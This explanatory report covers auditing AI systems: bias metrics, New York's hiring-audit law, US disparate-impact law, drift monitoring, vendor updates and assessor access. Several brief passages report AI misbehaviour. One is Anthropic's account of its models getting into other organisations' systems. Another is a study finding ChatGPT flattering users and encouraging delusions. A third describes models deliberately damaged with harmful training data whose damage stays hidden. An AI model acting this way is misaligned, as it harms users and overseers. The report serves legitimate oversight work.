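Testing combinations of categories, such as sex and race, can reveal a problem that testing each category separately misses. For example, suppose a lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women in each of two groups, A and B. It approves 60 men and 60 women in group A, and 60 men but only 40 women in group B. The impact ratio is 0.83 for women overall and for group B overall, so both pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for women in group B is 0.67, which fails. Testing combinations also means smaller samples and more false alarms. Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 combinations. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one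 false alarm is about half.

Outcome records can themselves be biased. Suppose staff phone late payers in group A and agree a new schedule, but send late payers in group B straight to debt collectors and record a default. A model trained on those records will overstate group B's risk, yet it will look well calibrated because the assessor is checking it against the same records. Statistics won't expose this, so the assessor has to ask the collections team what they do when a payment is late.

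As in the back-test, lenders have no repayment data for rejected applicants, so no real lender could calculate the false positive rates in the table above from its own records. The assessor may be able to buy credit records showing how rejected applicants repaid other companies' loans, though people who found a loan elsewhere are probably better risks than those who didn't. A cleaner method is for the lender to approve a small random sample of people just above the cut-off and see whether they repay. This costs money and provides little information about applicants far above the cut-off. The impact ratio requires only decisions and group labels, which probably helps explain its appeal to lawmakers.

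### Tests that change only a name

The chat assistant may give some people worse answers, even though it doesn't approve or reject anyone. Assessors can test for this by sending it pairs of messages that are identical except for a name or some other sign of the writer's group. Researchers have long tested employers the same way, with matched job applications.

Suppose the assessor sends 1,000 pairs of questions about borrowing and records whether each answer mentions the lender's cheapest loan. Both answers mention it in 820 pairs and neither does in 100. In 55 pairs, only the customer with a group A name hears about the cheapest loan, and in 25 pairs only the one with a group B name does. If names made no difference, the 80 mismatched pairs should split about evenly, with between 31 and 49 on each side 95% of the time, so a split of 55 to 25 is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall rates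 are 87.5% and 84.5%, an impact ratio of 0.97, which passes the four-fifths rule. Whether a gap of three percentage points matters is a separate question, but at 50,000 conversations a year it affects many people.

Whoever marks the assistant's answers should not see the names used in the prompts. The assessor should also send some pairs of prompts with the same name in both, to measure how much the answers vary when the name stays the same. Each group needs many names, since any one name also suggests an age, a social class and perhaps a religion.

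Transluce used much the same approach when it varied the identity of the person asking, and found only small effects on average. A small average can hide larger effects on particular questions, so the assessor should also read the pairs of answers that don't match.

The assistant may also understand customers less well if they write in a dialect or a second language. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) addresses this kind of harm. The assessor can look for it by asking the same question in several dialects, preferably with help from people who speak them. Swapping names is nearly useless for testing the default model, which never receives the applicant's name. That model can still disadvantage a group through postcodes or job histories.

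### What New York City requires

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

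An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary on its website. It must also notify candidates and tell them how to ask for an alternative, though it doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The audit must also include the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They could do so for the small version of group B, whose 20 applicants are just under 2% of the 1,020 total.

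Comparing groups at the median score can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer actually uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women get scores, and 500 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of those are men, women are interviewed at 0.43 times the rate of men.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability, or test whether high scorers do the job better. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same software, even if it contributed little or none of that data itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can also exclude historical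 data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the report discloses the exclusion.

### How few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that a manager's opinion counts for more than the score, which exempts the tool from the law. As a result, two companies can use identical software and only one of them may need an audit. The researchers call this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One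 employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. The sample was largely companies that hire graduates of one university, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad ratio can help someone sue the employer, so the published audits probably show less bias than the full set of audits would.

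Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That percentage can be high even if most ratios are above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone, which supports testing by race and by combinations of race and sex.

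The audits were often poor. Some information on sex or race was missing in 83% of them. In the researchers' worst-case calculation, described above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if people whose sex or race was unknown resembled the rest. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the most favoured group is the point of comparison. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which cannot be used to measure how the tool treats people.

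### The Comptroller's review and what has changed since

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received just two complaints about AI hiring tools during the review period, July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The difficulty of complaining may be one reason. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to test it, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

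The city department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing, who may be the bigger problem.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, describes the city's response. The city department accepted 10 of the state audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Enforcement therefore still depends mainly on complaints from job seekers, who may not know that software rejected them.

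Enforcement may become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of the tools' effects on employees but does not change what the audits must contain.

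A federal decision could disrupt the audits more. Local Law 144 takes its categories of race and sex from a form that larger US employers have had to file with the EEOC every year since 1966. The agency voted in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*) and on 8 December to drop it (Associated Press, 2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*). The city may need to write its own list of categories, and employers now have one less reason to collect the data.

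### Should the law fix a narrow measure?

A law that names one measure stops companies from choosing whichever measure makes them look best. The impact ratio is also cheap to calculate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that two employees of an audit firm built to run the New York tests. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, which makes it a suitable criterion in the accountants' sense. And because the New York audits report roughly the same kinds of figures, Gerchick and colleagues could combine them and find the faults.

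The main objection to bias audits is that readers mistake a small calculation for a verdict on fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. This could happen, for example, when an audit pools different jobs, since a tool that favours one group for sales jobs and another for warehouse jobs can look balanced overall. An employer can also improve its ratio by letting nearly everyone through the automated stage and doing most of the selection later.

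Both sides have a point, but the New York evidence doesn't show that the impact ratio is the wrong place to start. The worst failures came from letting employers decide whether the law applied to them and from weak checks on the few published audits. Adding calibration and error rates would not have fixed either problem. A better law would keep the ratio as a minimum and require it at the cut-off the employer actually uses. It would also make employers publish the counts behind each ratio so that others can recalculate it, and let assessors add other measures and explain why they chose them.

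### US law in late 2026

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. In hiring, a disparate-impact case has traditionally had three steps. First, the worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. Second, the employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. Third, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. An impact ratio is evidence for the first step only.

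The federal government has turned against disparate impact since an executive order in April 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The old wording had barely changed since 1977. The CFPB now holds that the Act never covered disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written by consumer lawyers, counters that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

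Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own rules. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change will probably matter most for products such as credit cards, car finance and personal loans. Applicants for the invented lender's main product are therefore among those who have lost the most federal protection.

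Title VII of the Civil Rights Act itself provides for disparate-impact claims in hiring, so an agency can't abolish them. But on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the narrower test the office proposed. Selection procedures would be presumed relevant to the job, and an employer would need only a rational business reason for them. Workers would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and would have to show that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. The office reasoned that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race.

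The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former head of the EEOC, maintains that the provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and workers can still sue.

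The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official source, because the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines that contain it. National Law Review reports a projected effective date of January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. The Office of Personnel Management removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules in July, though NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

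An assessor who finds a ratio of 0.75 at the lender can no longer describe it simply as a possible breach of federal credit rules. The finding could still matter under state law, and to an investor who will hold the loans for years and doesn't want to rely on the next administration, or a court, reading the Act the same way. The assessor should name the law and date each legal criterion is based on, and report the ratio whether or not a regulator currently asks for it.

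## What must be checked again after deployment?

The lender's back-test, the assistant's error rate and the impact ratios each describe one version of a system over one period. Even if correct, they can mislead someone who reads them six months later. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the system's behaviour. Each kind needs its own check, because a check that catches one can miss the others.

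### When the applicants change

Suppose the lender starts advertising on a price-comparison website, and the people who arrive from there have more debt than its earlier applicants. The default model is the same as before, but it is now scoring a different population. Credit analysts often measure this with the *population stability index*, which compares the spread of scores in two periods. The lender sorts applicants into bands by estimated risk and calculates:

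index = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is a band's share of applicants in the old period, *a* is its share in the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share stays the same, and a positive amount if its share rises or falls.

The lender chose its bands so that each held 25% of applicants at launch. A year later, the shares are 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

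| Band | Old share (*e*) | New share (*a*) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest risk | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Total | | | | | 0.105 |

Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one. By that rule, the lender has just enough drift to investigate. But the cut-offs are only conventions, and they don't depend on the consequences of a bad decision. If the lender merged its four bands into two, the same applicants would give an index of 0.093, which counts as stable.

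The cut-offs are also the same for every sample size. Suppose the population hasn't changed, and the lender compares 100 applicants from each period. Chance alone would push the four-band index above 0.1 about one time in six. With 10,000 applicants from each period, chance would rarely push it above 0.002, so an index of 0.02 would reflect a real change that the lender would dismiss under the usual rule. The lender would do better to calculate how much the index normally varies between past months and set a limit from that.

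Even a large, real change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make the decisions worse. If the new applicants in the top band default as often as the model predicts, the lender is right to reject more people than before. The index also doesn't show the direction of the change. Shares of 35%, 20%, 15% and 30%, in any order, would also give about 0.105.

A high index is therefore a reason to investigate, starting with the data. The comparison website may be sending monthly incomes to a model built for annual ones. Calculating the index for each input, as well as for the final score, makes a fault like that much easier to find.

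### When the same applicants repay differently

The relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs look normal. Suppose a large local employer announces that it will close. People with permanent jobs there have always been good borrowers, and their applications look the same as last year's. The stability index stays near zero, but more of these borrowers will default.

The only direct check is to compare estimates with what happened, as the back-test does, but a borrower may default many months after taking out the loan. This problem is common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites research that describes the true outcomes needed for monitoring as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

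Measuring default rates too early can give misleading figures. Suppose the lender has 1,000 loans, all a year old, and 40 have defaulted, a rate of 4%. If it makes another 1,000 loans this month, the default rate across all its loans drops to 2%, because the new borrowers have not had time to default.

The lender should compare loans at the same age. Suppose 2% of the borrowers from early last year were two payments behind after four months, and 4% had defaulted after twelve. Among this year's borrowers, 3% are two payments behind after four months. If the twelve-month default rate is again twice the early arrears rate, about 6% of this group will default. That ratio can change, for instance if the lender has started offering payment holidays. So the early figure can justify tighter lending for now, but the lender still has to do the full comparison when the loans are twelve months old.

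### People who adapt

People change how they behave once they get used to a system. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in a NIST workshop called this "interpretive drift". If a popular forum post claims that the lender favours loans for home improvements, the share of applicants who give that reason might jump from 20% to 45%. The stability index for that one answer would be about 0.30, even if the overall scores hardly changed. The lender can check whether the answers are still true by asking a random sample of borrowers for receipts.

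Loan officers adapt as well. They may overrule the model in 4% of cases in the first year and in 0.5% two years later. The model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading the applications. The lender can find out by adding a few invented applications with an obvious error, such as a salary with an extra zero, and counting how many the officers catch.

### Decisions that shape later data

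The lender sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If the model wrongly rejects nearly all taxi drivers, in a few years the repayment records will contain almost none, and a retrained model will have little evidence to correct the mistake. The best defence is to approve a small random sample of applicants above the cut-off, which also helps with bias testing. The lender has to keep doing this, because a sample from three years ago can't show whether the model is wrong about today's taxi drivers.

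Acting on a prediction can also make the prediction look wrong. Suppose a lender's staff phone every borrower with an estimated risk of 8% to 12% and offer help with budgeting. Defaults in that group fall from 10% to 7%, so the model seems to overestimate risk. The data team retrains it on the new records, the estimates fall below 8%, staff stop phoning, and defaults go back up to 10%. Comparing estimates with outcomes would mislead the lender at every step. The lender has to record whom staff phoned and, if it can do so fairly, leave a few randomly chosen borrowers out of the scheme for comparison.

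### When the vendor changes the model

The assurance case for the lender's assistant left one objection unresolved: the vendor can update the language model without notice. The lender can log its own changes to the instructions, tools and documents, but it has to keep testing how the assistant behaves to detect changes the vendor makes.

The usual method is to rerun a fixed set of questions on a schedule and after every known change. Suppose the lender has 600 questions that the staff who write the assistant's instructions have never seen. The assistant gets 6 wrong in May and 20 wrong in June. Because the questions are the same, the lender can compare the two runs answer by answer. It finds that 3 answers were wrong both times, 3 went from wrong to right, and 17 went from right to wrong. By the same reasoning as in the test with paired names, chance would produce a split at least as uneven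 as 17 to 3 about 0.3% of the time.

An assistant that varies its answers will give slightly different results each time it is tested, even if it hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends a *null test*, which compares two runs of the same unchanged model. If eight of the lender's 600 answers normally switch between right and wrong, the test can't reliably detect an update that breaks three. A report of "no change" should include the smallest change that the test could reliably have found. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the variation came from the model under test and not from the AI model that marked the answers, so extra questions improved the precision more than a better marker would have.

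Kaplan deliberately damaged two small open models by training them further on medical advice, some of which was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the seven clearly did. The lender should report results by topic because an overall score can hide such changes.

The other, more surprising result came from a model that could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its own training advice was harmful. The damage showed only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A lender that turns reasoning down to save money should therefore retest the assistant, even though the model is the same. Kaplan's evidence comes from small models that were deliberately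 damaged, so it doesn't show how often ordinary vendor updates cause this kind of hidden change.

A fixed set of questions also goes out of date. Staff have to correct the expected answers when an interest rate changes, and the set won't cover products launched after it was written. The lender can add new questions to each run, as long as it reports their results separately so that results on the original questions remain comparable between runs.

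### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same prompts. On the task of judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but the debate about it is still useful to anyone designing a fixed set of questions.

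Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 answered "not prime" almost every time, so it scored close to 50%. It had also stopped showing its working, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

Chen and colleagues also measured *mismatch*, the share of prompts for which two versions give different final answers. A deployer can use this measure without knowing the right answers. In a second maths task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. The measure needs a baseline because even a single version can give different answers to the same prompt. According to Kaplan, the researchers found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they asked the same version again.

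The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime". This switch had looked like a collapse in mathematical skill. The study had also marked code as a failure if the model put extra text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

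The later version of the study used a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, which answers part of the objection, because a model that always guessed "prime" could not have scored 84% on it. But the two teams chose their non-primes differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor removed any number with a factor below 30. Both results are consistent with the March model recognising the easy non-primes and guessing on the hard ones.

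For the lender, the distinction between ability and behaviour mostly affects how to fix the problem. If the new model can still give the right answer, rewriting the instructions may be enough. Either way, applicants get wrong answers until the problem is fixed, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changes in behaviour can break products built on a model. Their criticism also implies that the lender's own test questions should include some where the right answer is yes and some where it is no, and that the lender should score format separately from content.

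A newer study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a more dramatic change. It tested how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusion or believe in conspiracies, with another AI model playing the user in 20-turn conversations. In October 2025 the researchers compared their results with those of a benchmark from August, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed.

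Fourteen prompts is a small sample, an AI model did the marking for this comparison, and different teams ran the two tests. But an older model, ChatGPT-4o, had about the same results in both months, which makes it less likely that a difference in method caused the reversal. A deployer can still compare later results with a dated one, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that existing safety tests are "practically for naught" if a model can change so much the next day.

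The same study found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ordinary chat window. The lender should therefore run at least some of its questions through its own website. It should also choose a dated version of the language model if the vendor offers one, because the vendor can replace the model behind a name that ends in "latest".

### Alarms and false alarms

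The lender has weekly figures and needs a rule for when to react. A *control chart* plots each figure against limits based on normal variation. Suppose staff check 500 real answers from the assistant every week, and normally 1% are wrong. The expected number of errors is 5, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 2.2. Engineers commonly set the limit three standard deviations above the average, which is 11.7 here, so 12 errors in a week would trigger an investigation. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance about once every four years. If the error rate doubled to 2%, it would take about three weeks, on average, to trigger an investigation.

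Smaller changes can go unnoticed for months. A *cumulative sum* chart catches them sooner. Each week the lender adds the number of errors above six to a running total and investigates when the total reaches ten. A week with fewer than six errors reduces the total, but never below zero. Four weeks with 8, 9, 7 and 10 errors would trigger an investigation, although none of them reaches 12.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the lender runs one test a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it tracks 20 measures this way, it can expect an average of one false alarm a week, and the staff will soon learn to ignore alarms.

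The lender could widen its limits, but then it would miss more real changes. It can also repeat the test on a fresh sample before declaring a problem. The chance of two false alarms in a row is one in 400, which cuts the expected number of false alarms from 52 a year to about three. Waiting for a second sample is reasonable when the assistant has misquoted a fee, but if the agent has paid a loan into the wrong account, staff should stop the payments before testing again.

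### A schedule of checks

Nobody has settled how often to check a deployed system. Rao and colleagues gathered views from more than 250 participants in three workshops and from 87 papers, but left the question open. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The NIST report recommends no timetable, but it sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. These categories are useful for spotting gaps, since a lender, for example, could easily cover the first two and forget the rest.

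Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to the speed at which its subject changes. Automated checks run continuously on things that can change any day, such as the configuration. Releases and serious incidents trigger a review of their own. Slower matters, such as governance and safety culture, get a deep assessment once or twice a year. For the lender, the schedule could look like this:

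| What may change | Check | When |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's behaviour | Fixed questions and a sample of real answers | Every week, and after any update |
| Applicants' details | Stability index, missing or impossible values | Every month |
| Instructions, tools or cut-off | Tests of every claim the change could affect | Before the change takes effect |
| Repayment | Early arrears by age of loan | Every month |
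| Accuracy of the default model | Full back-test | When each group of loans is a year old |
| Differences between groups | Impact ratios and error rates | Every quarter, and after a change of cut-off |
| An incident | Search for the cause and for similar cases | Immediately |
| Management and oversight | Interviews and a review of decisions | Once or twice a year |

The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 sets no interval for repeat checks, the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents calls for quarterly retests, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

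### Findings that expire

A schedule helps the lender, but an investor may still be relying on last year's report. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse, or drop to a lower status, when those conditions no longer hold. They call this *live certification*. For the assistant, a finding might read: "At most 2% of answers about personal loans are wrong. This applies to configuration 14 and to questions in English, until 30 June." If the lender installs configuration 15 in April, the finding lapses then. The end date limits how long the finding stands if something changes and nobody notices.

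Each finding should lapse separately. New instructions for the assistant, for example, don't affect the back-test of the default model. An alarm should have a milder effect than a known change. If the stability index jumps, the assessor can mark the finding as under review rather than lapsed, because the model may be handling the new applicants well.

It is hard to decide which changes matter. Accountants have working conventions for how large an error must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for when a change to an AI system requires a new certification. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions cancelled the certificate, the lender would be tempted to leave mistakes alone. But the certificate might never lapse if the lender could decide for itself which changes were minor. Agreeing in advance which changes are allowed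 avoids both problems, and American regulators already do this for medical devices.

### Change plans for medical AI

A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device. This is slow for software that improves with new data, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without asking again.

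FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. A *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, with pass marks set in advance. An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and they must stay within the device's intended use.

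The manufacturer should also tell users that the device has such a plan, what has changed, and how well the device now performs. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission. Departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

A plan for the lender's default model might allow the data team to retrain it every year on new repayment records. The new version could go live only if its estimates fall within the agreed range in every risk band and no group's impact ratio drops by more than a set amount. Using the model for mortgages would fall outside the plan and require a new assessment. The lender has no equivalent of the FDA to authorise its plan, but it can agree the plan with its assessor so that the findings still apply after any change the plan allows.

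This works less well for the assistant, because a device manufacturer chooses its own updates, whereas the lender may not know what its vendor is planning. If the lender uses a dated version of the language model, it can treat each move to a newer version as a planned change and test it first. But this only postpones the move, because vendors retire old versions. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept them available for only a few months.

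Change plans also mainly cover the manufacturer's changes to the device. A device can get worse without an update, because hospitals change their procedures or treat different patients. StarFish Medical, a device design firm, says in its summary of the FDA's guidance that a plan should explain how the manufacturer will monitor real-world performance after an update. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that the agency goes further in a separate draft, where it says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

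The FDA still has basic questions about how to monitor deployed AI systems. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which is not guidance, the agency noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals and manufacturers what they measure and what prompts them to look more closely. The American system is therefore a good model for handling deliberate changes, but it is much less developed for detecting accidental ones.

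### Who runs the checks, and who checks them?

Most of this work falls to the lender, as the deployer, because only it has the applications, repayment records and chat logs. The vendor can watch for faults in its language model, but it doesn't know the lender's interest rates. An outside assessor who visits once a year can't replace weekly checks, but can find out whether the lender runs them and whether they work.

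The simplest test is to recalculate the figures for a randomly chosen month from the raw records. The assessor should also read the log of alarms and follow a few through to a decision. A log with no alarms is suspicious. If the lender's limits should produce about three false alarms a year and the log has none in two years, either the limits are wrong or nobody is recording the alarms.

Planting a fault in a copy of the system gives better evidence of whether the monitoring works than any document does. The assessor can, for example, put a wrong interest rate in the product documents or double every applicant's income, then time how long the monitoring takes to detect the fault. The assessor can also send a few of their own questions through the public website each month without telling the lender when. If the answers get worse while the lender's own test results stay the same, the lender's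 fixed test questions have probably leaked or become outdated.

The findings can't lapse on time if the lender hides a change or forgets to log it. The assessor can compare the change log with the vendor's release notes and the dates on the files themselves. To make later edits to the log detectable, the lender can send the assessor a digital fingerprint of it every day, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the earlier entries. The fingerprint can't reveal a change that nobody logged, which is another reason for the assessor to keep asking questions through the website.

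Finally, someone has to act on an alarm. A participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". At the lender, the assessor can ask who has the authority to switch off the assistant, then trigger a test alarm on a Saturday night to see whether that person answers the phone.

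## How much access and independence does an assessor need?

An assessor can't plant a fault in a copy of the lender's system, or recalculate a month's figures, unless the lender provides the copy and the records. *Access* is what the assessor can examine. *Independence* is freedom from anyone who could influence what the assessor examines, concludes or publishes. An assessor can have plenty of one and little of the other. The lender's data team has nearly complete access but very little independence, while a journalist typing questions into the public chat window is almost completely independent but has very little access.

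### What each kind of access reveals

With *black-box* access, the assessor can only send the system inputs and record the outputs. That is enough to find wrong interest rates, or scores that jump when an income changes slightly, but it is poor at finding rare faults. Suppose the lender's software reads an applicant's income as zero whenever the employer's name contains an ampersand, and one in 2,000 of the assessor's test applications has such a name. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the fault is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or 61%, while someone reading the code might spot it in an afternoon.

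Output tests are also better at showing what a system can do than what it can't. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, the kind of connection a customer's software uses. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR judged the model roughly in line with earlier trends, based partly on a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

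Logs and documents show what happened in real use. At the lender, they could reveal that a manager approved a change to the default model a week after the change went live. But logs leave out whatever nobody recorded, and a written procedure may describe steps that nobody follows.

An assessor can help just by asking for logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but METR's involvement led it to look again.

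Training data can explain a fault that other tests only detect. Suppose the lender has records of 50,000 past loans, of which 2,500 (5%) defaulted. The data team dropped 10,000 loans that borrowers had repaid early, because the file gave no final status for them. That raises the default rate in the data to 2,500 out of 40,000, or 6.25%, so the model learns to overestimate risk. A back-test would show that the estimates are too high, but only after a year or more. An assessor with access to the training records can find the mistake and its cause on the first day, though the records don't show how loan officers use the scores.

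*White-box* access covers the model's internal workings, chiefly its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the default model is a decision tree, the assessor can read every rule in it. One rule might add ten percentage points of risk for people under 25 who have moved house twice in a year. An assessor who changed one input at a time could easily miss that combination. A language model has too many weights to read this way, though an assessor can still run experiments on them. Access to the weights would not have revealed last year's leaflet in the assistant's document store.

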